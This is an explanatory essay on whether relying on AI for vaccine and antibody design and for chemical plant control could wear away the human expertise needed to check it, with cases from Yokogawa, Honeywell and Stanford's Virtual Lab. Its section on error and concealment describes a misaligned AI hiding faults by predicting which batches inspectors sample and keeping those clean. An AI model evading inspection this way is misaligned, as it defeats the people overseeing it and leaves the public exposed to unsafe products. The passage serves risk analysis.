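# Relying on AI in immunology and industrial chemistry when people can no longer check its work

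## The argument and why these two fields illustrate it

Immunology is the study of how the body recognises and fights infection, and of what happens when that defence fails or attacks the body itself. Industrial chemistry produces chemicals in bulk, including chlorine, fertiliser, plastics and the ingredients of medicines. In both fields, companies and laboratories have begun to give AI systems work that specialists used to do, such as proposing a molecule, predicting whether it will be toxic or adjusting a plant's controls. If AI does this work for long enough, the specialists who can judge it may retire without successors. Society could then depend on vaccines and chemicals that no one can check.

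Researchers who study AI risk have worried about this kind of dependence for years, mostly without a particular industry in mind. People could lose *checking expertise*, the ability to judge whether technical work is right without relying on the system that produced it. This is narrower than being educated or clever, since a country may have plenty of chemists but nobody who can tell whether a particular reactor will overheat.

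### The premises

The argument has five premises.

1. AI systems take over technical tasks because they do them better or more cheaply than people.
2. People learn to check such work largely by doing it.
3. Checking expertise therefore shrinks as AI takes over the tasks, while the output goes on looking good.
4. Only people with that expertise can find some of the errors.
5. In some fields an unnoticed error, or a sudden loss of the AI, could harm very many people.

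If all five hold, relying on AI in those fields can build up a risk of catastrophe during years when everything appears to be going well.

The claim that people learn to check work by doing it themselves depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how gained by doing a task that cannot be fully written down. A process chemist may be able to tell from the look of a slurry that a batch is going wrong without being able to explain how. If written procedures contained everything a checker needs to know, newcomers could learn from them, and it would not matter whether people or AI did the work. In Substrate's *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026), the writer Doug Belshaw observes that people usually need a skill themselves to judge whether an AI has done a job well. He thinks this is why AI tends to impress people most outside their own field.

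Expertise can shrink in two ways. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect of automation in 1983. *Never-skilling* happens when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine does the work that would have taught it. Belshaw traces the idea of deskilling to Harry Braverman's book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* and credits medical educators with distinguishing it from never-skilling. Never-skilling looks harder to undo, since an expert who has lost a skill can practise again, but a newcomer needs a teacher, and there may be none left. A separate problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect people whose skills are intact, so keeping the experts does not guarantee that anyone catches the errors.

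Researchers can already investigate whether people learn to check work by doing it, and whether some errors escape everyone but experts. The premise that AI takes over tasks because it is cheaper or better is true of some tasks today and a forecast about the rest. The premise that expertise will shrink is also a forecast, and it does not follow from the first two premises alone. It also assumes that no employer will pay people to keep practising work that a machine already does better.

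The last premise combines a fact, that some plants and medicines can hurt many people at once, with a forecast of how large the harm would be. It also covers two different events. One is an unnoticed error, which does damage because nobody can find it. The other is a sudden loss of the AI, for example through a cyberattack or because a supplier shuts down. This involves no error in the work, but it causes harm if nobody left can do the job. Being able to run a plant is different from being able to judge how an AI runs it.

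The usual measure of how much work AI can do alone is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by human working time. An AI agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its tasks are largely software tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete on METR's original chart doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with tasks estimated to take people far longer, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The trend is more certain than the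 horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. AI has improved more slowly at work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on her organisation's own tasks, and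 none met the standard it sets for employees.

Much of the work in immunology and industrial chemistry is slow to check. Nobody can verify a vaccine's long-term safety by running a program, and a flaw in a plant's design may take years to appear. So AI may take over expert work in these fields later than it did in software, which weakens the first premise for now. But where firms do hand this work to AI, no automatic test will catch its errors.

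### Honest error and concealment

The phrase "unnoticed error" covers two dangers. A system that people built and used in good faith can be wrong, or it can be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned system may also hide what it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent.

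One accident happened during the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers inverted a sign by mistake, so training rewarded what it should have penalised, and the model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it had finished. Anyone who can read could have spotted this problem, but a wrong prediction about how a protein will behave in the body is not obvious in the same way.

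A checker's chance of finding a fault depends on how well they can recognise it as well as on how much they examine. If a fault affects a share *p* of batches, and an inspector examines *n* batches at random and recognises a faulty one with probability *s*, the chance of missing the fault altogether is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. When 1% of batches are faulty and 300 are examined, an inspector who recognises every faulty batch has about a 5% chance of missing the fault, while one who recognises only one in ten has about a 74% chance. An inspector who has no idea what the fault looks like will miss it however many batches they examine.

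Inspectors can make up for some lost skill by sampling more batches if the system's errors are unintentional and the inspectors still have a little skill. The formula fails when the system hides problems, because a system that can predict which batches an inspector will pick can keep those batches clean. Catching this takes someone who understands the process well enough to look in places the system did not prepare.

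The argument applies even if AI systems are aligned and make only honest mistakes, so a reader who doubts that they will ever scheme against their makers can still accept all five premises. Misalignment makes the same loss of expertise more dangerous.

### From Forster to "enfeeblement"

The worry is older than computers. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined humanity living underground, each person in a separate room, while one worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Its designers left full directions, but their successors each mastered only a portion of these, until in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The authorities abolish respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface, and almost no one objects. Then gasping sounds creep into the music and the bath water begins to stink. People complain at first, then get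 used to it. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. Late in the crisis, the authorities want the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Soon afterwards the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die.

Forster's short story is not evidence, but its order of events is close to that of the modern argument. In both, the written directions remain after the people who understood them are gone, and the fallback is lost well before the failure comes. But Forster's characters can hear that the music is wrong and have every chance to act, while the modern argument assumes that the output still looks good, which would leave people in a worse position.

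Researchers now call this condition *enfeeblement*, a word the computer scientist Stuart Russell used for the danger that people will gradually lose the know-how needed to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) takes up his idea and treats the loss of meaningful engagement with the world as the deeper harm. The argument about immunology and chemistry is more modest and concerns only whether anyone could still take charge of the work.

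An earlier paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), comes nearer to it. The paper defines human enfeeblement as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through AI assistance or interference, and links it to the mismanagement of hazardous technologies inherited from previous generations. A chemical plant is a good example of such a technology. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that people keep measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory so that they would notice a decline. Those tests would probably miss the loss of checking expertise, because a population could score well on all of them and still contain nobody who can tell whether a safety study is sound.

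In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) tie enfeeblement to competition between firms. They argue that a company that keeps its staff while rivals switch to cheaper AI will fare like a clothing maker that kept its manual looms. In their account, people hand over one function after another for convenience. Society's problems grow faster and more complex, partly because of AI, and relying on AI still more may be the only feasible response. People then have little reason to acquire knowledge, and they come to depend on AI completely without any AI having seized power. Grey and Segerie add that people may lose the ability to recognise when an AI's recommendation is inappropriate, and so miss the sign that they should stop delegating. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have since used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a broader process in which people lose influence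 over the institutions they depend on.

The mechanism is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues reason from incentives and compare the outcome to the film *WALL-E* without measuring lost skill. A claim about the whole of civilisation is also very hard to test. A single industry is easier to study, because researchers can find out who still does a given task, who could take it over and how those people learned to do it.

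### A vaccine and a water-treatment chemical

The measles vaccine, an everyday product of immunology, contains a weakened live virus that prompts the immune system to build defences against the real one. A parent whose vaccinated child doesn't catch measles can't tell whether the vaccine worked, because the child might never have met the virus anyway. A dose that lost its strength in a warm van can look just like a good one, and the difference shows only when health authorities compare infection rates across large numbers of people. Rare side effects are just as hard for one family to detect. Someone who takes a headache pill can at least tell whether the headache went away, but most people who receive a vaccine are healthy both before and after it.

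An example from industrial chemistry is sodium hypochlorite, a chlorine compound that many waterworks add to drinking water to kill germs. A household may smell an overdose, but it cannot tell whether the dose was large enough or whether the chemical contained an impurity such as bromate, which can form during manufacture if the salt used contains bromide. If such an impurity harmed people slowly, hardly anyone would trace their illness to the water.

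Users of both products therefore rely on strangers: the manufacturer's laboratory, the inspector and the regulator. This generally works. Grey and Segerie cite pharmaceuticals as an industry in which fierce competition has rarely led companies to cut corners on safety, because regulators demand extensive testing before a drug reaches the market and failures bring enormous liability. This counts against the argument, since AI would enter a field that already has strong habits of checking. But the arrangement protects people only while someone in it has the expertise to check the work. A regulator who relies on the same kind of AI as the manufacturer can keep signing approvals long after losing the ability to judge what is being approved.

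In industrial chemistry, the plant itself is a further hazard. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a Union Carbide subsidiary. It killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million more. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the company had let equipment maintenance and staff training decline as profits fell. AI had no part in the disaster, but Bhopal establishes the factual half of the last premise and suggests that a struggling firm will cut training, among other things.

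Even Bhopal falls far short of a catastrophe as Grey and Segerie define it, which would affect at least roughly a tenth of the world's population. An accident at one plant could not affect that many people. A single vaccine design can reach more than a billion, so a mistake in the design could affect far more people than a mistake at one factory, though doctors would have time to notice any harm that appeared early. Otherwise, damage on this scale would require the same error in many places at once, or the failure of something whole populations need every day, such as clean water. The risk of such a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how widely the same AI systems spread through the two industries and how much control people give them.

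## How chemical plants hand control to AI

Chemical plants ran on automatic control long before anyone tried machine learning in them. Equipment makes most of the small adjustments, and people step in when something unusual happens. Companies are now handing some of these interventions to AI. The added danger depends on which part of the control system the AI replaces and which parts stay the same.

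### From the valve to the control room

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The substance that boils more easily rises as vapour and leaves near the top, while the rest collects at the bottom. The column's lowest layer of control consists of instruments that measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, and valves that change how much liquid or steam passes through the pipes.

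In the next layer up, each feedback loop compares one measurement with a target, called the *set point*, and moves a valve to close the gap. Some plants add *advanced process control* (APC), software that uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the set points accordingly.

A *distributed control system* (DCS) runs all these loops. Its computers are in different parts of the plant, and a network connects them to screens in the control room. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control equipment, says its CENTUM system, which it announced in June 1975, was the world's first DCS. Operators watch the screens, respond to alarms and change set points. They can also switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves.

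The *safety instrumented system* is separate from the distributed control system (DCS). It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts down part or all of the plant when a pressure, temperature or level passes a fixed limit, whatever the DCS or the operator is doing. This separation limits the harm a bad human or AI controller can do, and it is a strong reason to doubt that AI control of a plant would lead to disaster. But the system responds only to dangers that engineers foresaw, and it will not stop a plant from making an impure product. People who understand the process also have to choose the system's limits and test its equipment.

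### What an operator can inspect

Most feedback loops use *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control, which sets the valve by a short formula:

*u* = *u*₀ + *P*·*e* + *I*·∫*e* d*t* + *D*·d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the valve opening, *u*₀ is its starting position, and *e* is the error, which is the set point minus the measurement. *P*, *I* and *D* are fixed numbers that engineers choose for each loop. The first term after *u*₀ depends on the current error, the next on the error that has built up over time, and the last on how fast the error is changing.

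Suppose a tank's target level is 50% and its actual level is 48%, so the error is 2 percentage points. The errors since the loop started add up to 15 point-minutes, and the error is shrinking by 0.5 points a minute. With *P* = 1.5, *I* = 0.2 and *D* = 1, the three terms are 3, 3 and −0.5. If the inlet valve started at 40%, the loop opens it to 45.5%.

Anyone who knows the three constants can repeat this calculation and predict what the loop will do next. The terms also help people find faults. If the built-up error keeps growing and the valve signal rises with it, but the level does not move, the valve is probably stuck.

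According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control works poorly when several disturbances occur at once or the target changes often. APC works poorly when there is sudden vaporisation or a large change in the raw material. In those conditions, experienced operators switch off the automatic control and work the valves by hand. Yokogawa's AI is meant to take over this manual work.

A learned controller has many parameters that are fitted together in training, rather than a short list of constants that each mean something. The valve position it produces for a given level may also depend on the weather, the steam flow and recent plant conditions. Engineers can test it by feeding it thousands of plant states and plotting the response, but they cannot calculate its next output by hand, and good behaviour in two tested states does not guarantee good behaviour in a state between them. Yokogawa lists "explainable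 operation" among the benefits of its AI controller but gives no example of an explanation.

### How FKDPP learned to run a column

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller in 2018 and named it Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a *reward*, and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to higher scores.

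The method's name describes how it keeps the learning manageable. Dynamic policy programming limits how far the controller's behaviour can shift from one round of training to the next. A kernel measures similarity, and the method uses it to estimate how good an action would be in a new state from similar states in training. "Factorial" means that the method divides the choice of action valve by valve. Ten valves with ten positions each have ten billion combinations, but the method needs to evaluate only a hundred individual positions.

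The developers first tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulation of an entire chemical plant. They then looked for a real unit that nobody had managed to automate. They found one at the chemical company JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so a change in the liquid level can spoil the product. The column runs partly on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and partly on steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can quickly upset the balance. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that the plant's staff had tried to automate the two main valves with the DCS and APC and failed, so operators worked them by hand.

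FKDPP reads the plant's sensors and sets the positions of both valves directly, without going through an ordinary control loop. Engineers trained it on a simulation built from the column's design data, where its mistakes could not damage the plant.

They also had to choose the reward. A simple one for such a column would be −(level error) − *λ* × (steam used), where *λ* sets how much saving steam matters. Suppose one valve strategy leaves the level 3 points off target and uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour, while another leaves it 1 point off and uses 12 tonnes. With *λ* = 0.5 they score −8 and −7, so training favours the steadier level. With *λ* = 2 they score −23 and −25, so training favours saving steam. A poor choice of *λ* can therefore produce a controller that scores well but runs the column badly. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, called reward design the key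 to reinforcement learning and credited the controller's reliability to the process knowledge built into it.

Before letting the AI control any valves, the two companies compared its choices with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They then ran it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage the operators typed the AI's suggested valve positions into the DCS themselves. Engineers connected the AI to CENTUM only after these tests. They kept the existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

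This careful procedure relied on veteran operators, who could judge the AI's instructions because they had spent years working those valves themselves. If a new controller needs approval in fifteen years, the plant's operators may only have watched the AI work the valves.

### From a 35-day trial to a standard function

The trial ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the AI kept the level under control through changes in the weather, that all the product met its specification and that people had to do little more than monitor the system. According to Yokogawa's own survey, this was the first time AI had directly adjusted a chemical plant's valves in this way.

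During the 35 days, several operators phoned one of the staff in charge to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The results suggest that those moves were sound, but an operator who sees an unfamiliar move cannot tell at that moment whether it is a clever solution or the start of a fault. According to the plant's staff, the operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to the AI, and people can learn new techniques by watching it. If they do, AI control could add to human expertise in some ways while giving them less practice in others.

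JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022, and the new company kept the controller running. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. They reported that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The figure doesn't cover the total steam use of the column or the plant, and it comes from a comparison at a single column, published by the seller and its customer.

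The companies observed no problems during the year, and the plant's staff later put the controller's reliability at 100%. A year is too short to establish that, because a controller that failed at random once a year on average would still have about a 37% chance of getting through a given year without a failure. Yokogawa's accounts of how the AI handles changes to the plant are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 the company wrote that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but it later wrote that a new version took over after the shutdown in April 2022.

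When Yokogawa asked the staff whether they had worried about letting AI run the plant, they answered that they could simply stop it and return to normal operation under the distributed control system (DCS). The plant's safety instrumentation makes stopping the AI less risky. But in normal operation, operators had adjusted these two valves by hand, because the DCS had never been able to control them. The fallback at Yokkaichi therefore depends on a manual skill that operators no longer practice while the AI controls the valves.

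Yokogawa announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. Further details come from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) and need some caution, because AI agents wrote and published that article without a human reading it first. According to the article, the FKDPP controller runs as a block inside the same field computers that run PID loops, and operators monitor it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The controller would look familiar to them even though they could not calculate its next action.

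The new version also has an AI Estimation function, which estimates a concentration or a product's quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each contributed. Such estimates are useful when laboratory results take hours. But if a plant uses one learned model to control a column and another to estimate the purity of its product, operators need occasional laboratory samples to find out whether both models are wrong.

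Yokogawa previously sold FKDPP as a separate service, so including it in CENTUM removes one obstacle to using it, but each unit still needs its own simulation and trained model. The method has also spread beyond chemical manufacturing. In October 2025, Yokogawa and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, announced that they had put several AI control agents into operation at a large gas facility. Le Fil IA reports preliminary savings there of 10 to 15% in steam and in amine, a chemical that removes acidic gases.

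### An AI control room at Borouge

FKDPP replaces people at two valves, while Honeywell's Experion Cognition makes recommendations and automated decisions across a control room. In particular, it tries to detect and correct abnormal situations before they set off alarms. Honeywell, an American maker of control systems, launched it on 9 June 2026 and has demonstrated it at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where Borouge makes plastics (Honeywell, 2026).

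Before the launch, Borouge had already run trials in 2025 and announced a successful proof of concept in January, according to Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry-first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026). Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* adds that the test took place in a live production environment. The reported potential gains were up to 20% in efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. These are estimates of what the technology might achieve if Borouge used it more widely, and Borouge has not reported achieving them. Borouge has also tried a competing product in a similar control-room trial with Yokogawa at the same site, which it announced in August 2025 (Borouge, 2025).

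Honeywell's announcement is a sales document. Its main performance figure is that in several pilots the system made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Extra minutes would help any operator, but the figure means little unless we also know how many problems the system missed and how often it gave false warnings. If it assessed a plant once a minute and gave a false warning only 0.1% of the time, operators would still get about ten false warnings a week and might soon learn to ignore the system's warnings.

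In the announcement, Honeywell presents the product as an answer to the retirement of long-serving operators, saying it would let less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. But that knowledge would be in the software, and following good advice does not teach an inexperienced operator to recognise bad advice. Operators have traditionally gained a veteran's knowledge by handling abnormal situations themselves.

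ENEOS Materials said it welcomed FKDPP partly because experienced staff were retiring. In both cases the companies describe AI as a response to expertise they were already losing. In the simplest version of the argument, AI arrives first and expertise shrinks afterwards. The two can reinforce each other, since a company that installs AI to cope with retirements has less reason to train successors. But a company that refused AI would still lose its experienced staff, and its plant might run less safely.

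The human role at Yokkaichi is fairly clear. People chose the target level, monitored the column, could stop the AI and decided when a new model was ready. Interlocks and safety instrumentation also remained in place. Honeywell does not specify which decisions its system made alone at Ruwais, which an operator had to approve, or how quickly an operator could overrule it. Without those facts, nobody outside the two companies can judge how autonomous the control room was.

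### Advice, alarms and paperwork

Other companies use AI only to advise. Evonik, a German chemical company, described such a system in November 2026 for plants at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions using known physics and chemistry, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Operators see a recommendation on a dashboard and make the final decision. In the first applications, the plants used about 6% less steam per unit of product.

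This arrangement is easier to check than FKDPP in one way, because an engineer who doubts a recommendation can run the original, slower simulation and compare the answers. The comparison would reveal where the AI had copied the simulation badly, but not errors in the simulation itself, since the AI learned from it.

The operator's final decision is a limited safeguard, because someone who has only a few moments and cannot repeat the calculation may accept every recommendation. The AI then controls the plant in practice. Evonik notes that operators traditionally keep a margin to be sure of the product's quality, which uses extra energy, and that its AI finds the balance between quality and energy use. Running with a thinner margin saves steam but leaves an operator less room for error if the AI is unavailable.

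AI can also affect which problems people notice. A control room may receive so many trivial alarms that operators overlook a serious one, so removing the trivial ones improves safety. Conventional methods can do much of this. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes how the refiner Rompetrol Rafinare used software from Emerson, another maker of control systems, to reduce nuisance alarms in line with an industry guideline. Emerson also offers AI agents for power and water plants, and Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) links their use to alarm management and finding the causes of faults. When engineers decide which alarms to suppress, they can write down their reasons for others to review, but if an AI decides from moment to moment, the operator may never learn which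 alarms it suppressed.

The same problem develops more slowly in safety paperwork. Plants keep records of inspections, near misses, hazard studies and requests to change equipment, often in separate files. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, describes AI agents that link these records and find patterns people might miss, such as an overdue valve inspection on a unit where workers have reported leaks. To guard against automation bias, Shah recommends giving reviewers a manageable workload and the evidence behind each warning. This helps them recognise false warnings. But if the AI misses a hazard, reviewers have no warning to check, and the hazard will be found only by someone who still reads the records or walks around the plant.

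### How common this is

There are few named cases of AI directly adjusting a plant's valves, and they come mostly from vendors. In an undated article, Yokogawa described the adoption of AI in industry as low. Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That figure indicates how far FKDPP could spread, but it includes control systems of every age. Neither Yokogawa's accounts of the Yokkaichi project nor Honeywell's launch announcement gives a total for the plants where AI makes control decisions without an operator's approval. The share of the industry that runs this way is therefore unknown, as is the number of plants that would be in trouble if one supplier's AI failed.

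It is also unclear how often operators still run these units by hand. Yokogawa reports as a benefit that its AI removed the need for manual inputs at Yokkaichi, but does not mention whether operators ever practice controlling the valves themselves. Monthly practice would give the plant a working fallback, but if operators last controlled the valves in 2022, they may no longer be able to run the plant without the AI. Managers could find out by running it for 72 hours with the AI turned off.

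## How AI takes on design, safety testing and review in immunology

An antibody drug goes through years of testing before most patients can receive it, whereas a bad instruction from an AI controller reaches a chemical plant's valves within seconds. Scientists choose a molecule, test it in the laboratory and look for signs of danger. They then give it to a few people, and later to hundreds or thousands, before a regulator decides whether to approve it. AI has begun to do parts of this work, including some of the regulator's. Some of the remaining checks need experts, but others could expose a bad drug even if nobody understood how the AI had designed it.

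### How a model proposes an antibody

An antibody is a Y-shaped protein that attaches to one particular target, such as a patch on the surface of a virus. Loops at the tips of the Y grip the target. How well they grip depends on their shape and electrical charge, which depend on the order of their amino acids, the 20 kinds of building block that make up proteins. A *monoclonal antibody* is a drug made of identical copies of one antibody. It can block a virus, or attach to one of the body's own proteins and interrupt a signal that causes disease.

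If a designer can vary ten positions in the loops, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion. No laboratory can make them all. Traditionally, researchers immunise an animal or sift through a large library of antibody fragments and keep whatever binds. AI lets them do much of the sifting on a computer. A *protein language model* trains on millions of natural proteins by guessing hidden amino acids from the ones around them. It can then score a mutation with a simple formula:

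score = ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the new amino acid at that position, and *q* is the probability it gives to the old one. If *p* is 12% and *q* is 3%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4, so the mutation makes the protein look more natural. A natural-looking protein may still not bind the target, and researchers use other models to predict binding from the protein's shape.

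### The Virtual Lab's 92 nanobodies

In *The Virtual Lab*, published in *Nature* in July 2025, Kyle Swanson and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the task of designing *nanobodies*, which are small antibody fragments, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Each agent was a language model with a role. One led the project, others acted as specialists such as an immunologist, and a critic looked for errors. Nanobodies are not vaccines, because they bind the virus themselves instead of training the body to do so. Stanford University (2025) nevertheless described the task as finding a better way to create a vaccine.

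The commentary *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how AI agents modified four known nanobodies to target the virus. The agents used a protein language model to score mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta, an older modelling program, to refine the result. They chose 92 designs using a weighted score that combined the predictions.

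People then made and tested the designs in the laboratory of John Pak, one of the project's leaders. Two designs stood out because they gained the ability to bind newer variants. A version of the nanobody Nb21 with four mutations bound JN.1 and KP.3, and an altered version of another nanobody, Ty1, bound JN.1. IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery* adds that more than 90% of the 92 designs bound the original virus. This is a modest result, because the agents had started from nanobodies that already did. About 2% succeeded at the harder task of binding newer variants, but two promising candidates are still a good result for a few days of design work.

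Particle News' *AI-Driven Virtual Lab Validates COVID Nanobodies* puts the human share of the workflow at roughly 1%. That figure can only cover the computer work, since people did all the laboratory testing. The people involved were also specialists. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food*, Pak, who leads a protein science group, said the agents' plan was creative without being outrageous or nonsensical. He could judge this because he already knew how scientists design proteins.

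A technician can easily test whether a nanobody binds its target without knowing anything about the AI model, so finding a binding failure does not take an expert. Expertise matters more in deciding what else to measure. An antibody might also stick to healthy tissue or form clumps in the vial, and a laboratory will miss these faults unless it tests for them.

### From the computer to patients

Reported success rates for other design systems have since been higher. According to the inventcures blog post *Antibodies from Thin Air*, 39% of the designs that Nabla Bio's JAM-2 system produced in one antibody format bound their targets. This figure is not directly comparable with the Virtual Lab's 2% because the targets were different.

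Companies also disagree about what counts as "AI-designed". Intelligibberish's *The Race to Put AI-Designed Antibodies Into Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that some apply the term to any antibody whose sequence came from a model, even if scientists improved it afterwards, while others reserve it for antibodies that need no laboratory changes. Most companies still combine AI with experiments. LabGenius, for example, typically runs four rounds of about six weeks each, during which its scientists see which designs fail and can work out why. If better models make these rounds unnecessary, scientists will get less practice at judging designs.

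Several of these drugs have reached patients. The most advanced is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that blocks TSLP, a protein involved in airway inflammation. In December 2025, its American developer, Generate:Biomedicines (2025), announced two Phase 3 trials with about 1,600 patients. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. The company says it engineered the antibody with AI, but this doesn't establish how much of the sequence a model chose. CenterWatch's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents* lists one of the trials as recruiting at the end of March 2026. Each participant receives the drug or a placebo over 52 weeks, so full results cannot arrive before 2027.

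In June 2026, Absci (2026) reported interim Phase 1 results for ABS-201, an antibody it is testing against hair loss. The drug appeared to be well tolerated, and its estimated half-life was at least 65 days, so patients might need only two or three injections over six months. But at least a seventh of a dose would still be in the body after six months, so doctors could not quickly remove the drug if it turned out to be harmful.

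AI is also being used to design cell therapies. In October 2026, doctors in Buffalo, New York, treated the first of 18 planned trial patients with GB-5267, an ovarian cancer therapy that Generate:Biomedicines designed with AI. The therapy uses the patient's own immune cells, with an added receptor that recognises the tumour. Nexithon Technologies' *Generate's GB-5267* (2026) explains that Generate ranked its designs by how well the cells killed, multiplied and survived, whereas developers have usually ranked them by how tightly the receptor binds.

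Clinical trials are a powerful check on AI-designed drugs because investigators can discover that a drug harms patients without understanding the model that designed it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a flawed design system would lead to widespread injury. But a trial can easily miss rare harm. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 100, there is an 83% chance that no one in an 18-person trial will be injured. If 800 patients receive a drug that injures one in 1,000, there is still a 45% chance that none of them will be injured. Investigators also have to decide what to measure and how long to follow the patients.

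AI may soon play a larger role in clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has proposed a pilot programme to evaluate AI in early-phase trials. Companies and academics asked the agency to clarify the programme's aims and set up a governance structure with specific metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

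### Why an immune response is hard to predict

Before a trial begins, developers try to estimate a drug's *immunogenicity*, its tendency to provoke an immune response. Vaccines need this response to work, but it is usually unwanted in an antibody drug. If the patient's immune system treats the drug as foreign, it may make antibodies that can stop the drug from working or cause an allergic reaction. This may happen only after months of treatment.

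The response often begins when an immune cell takes in the drug and cuts it into short pieces. Molecules called HLA display some of these pieces on the cell's surface. If a *helper T cell*, another kind of immune cell, recognises a piece as foreign, it can prompt other cells to make antibodies against the whole drug.

Software can predict part of this process. A chain of 120 amino acids contains 106 overlapping pieces of 15 amino acids each, and a model can estimate how well each piece will stick to a given HLA molecule. But HLA comes in thousands of variants, and each person has only a few. A piece that sticks well may never reach the cell's surface, or the patient's T cells may tolerate it. The response also depends on the dose, the patient's illness and any clumps that form in storage, which a model that uses only the sequence cannot account for.

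There is little evidence yet on how people's immune systems respond to AI-designed antibodies. The inventcures post describes what it calls the first test, in which T cells in samples from ten donors did not multiply in response. That is encouraging, but if 10% of people would react to an antibody, there is a 35% chance that a group of ten would include none of them. If 25% would react, the chance is about 6%.

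In vaccine design, a model can propose a piece of a virus that many HLA variants should display, but only studies in people can establish whether a vaccine containing it protects them and for how long. Because most people who receive a vaccine are healthy, developers also have to look for side effects rare enough to be accepted in a cancer drug.

### The plan to replace animal tests

Companies have traditionally tested a new antibody on animals, often monkeys, before giving it to people. In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to phase out many of these tests. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies*, calls this a significant departure from decades of practice. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* begins with monoclonal antibodies, then extends to other biological drugs and eventually to new chemical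 drugs.

Three kinds of evidence would replace animal tests: computer models, including AI, that predict how a drug will behave; laboratory tests on small models of human organs; and safety data from people who have already taken the drug, including those in other countries. Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, argued in the agency's announcement that this would bring safer treatments to patients faster and more reliably, while lowering research costs and drug prices.

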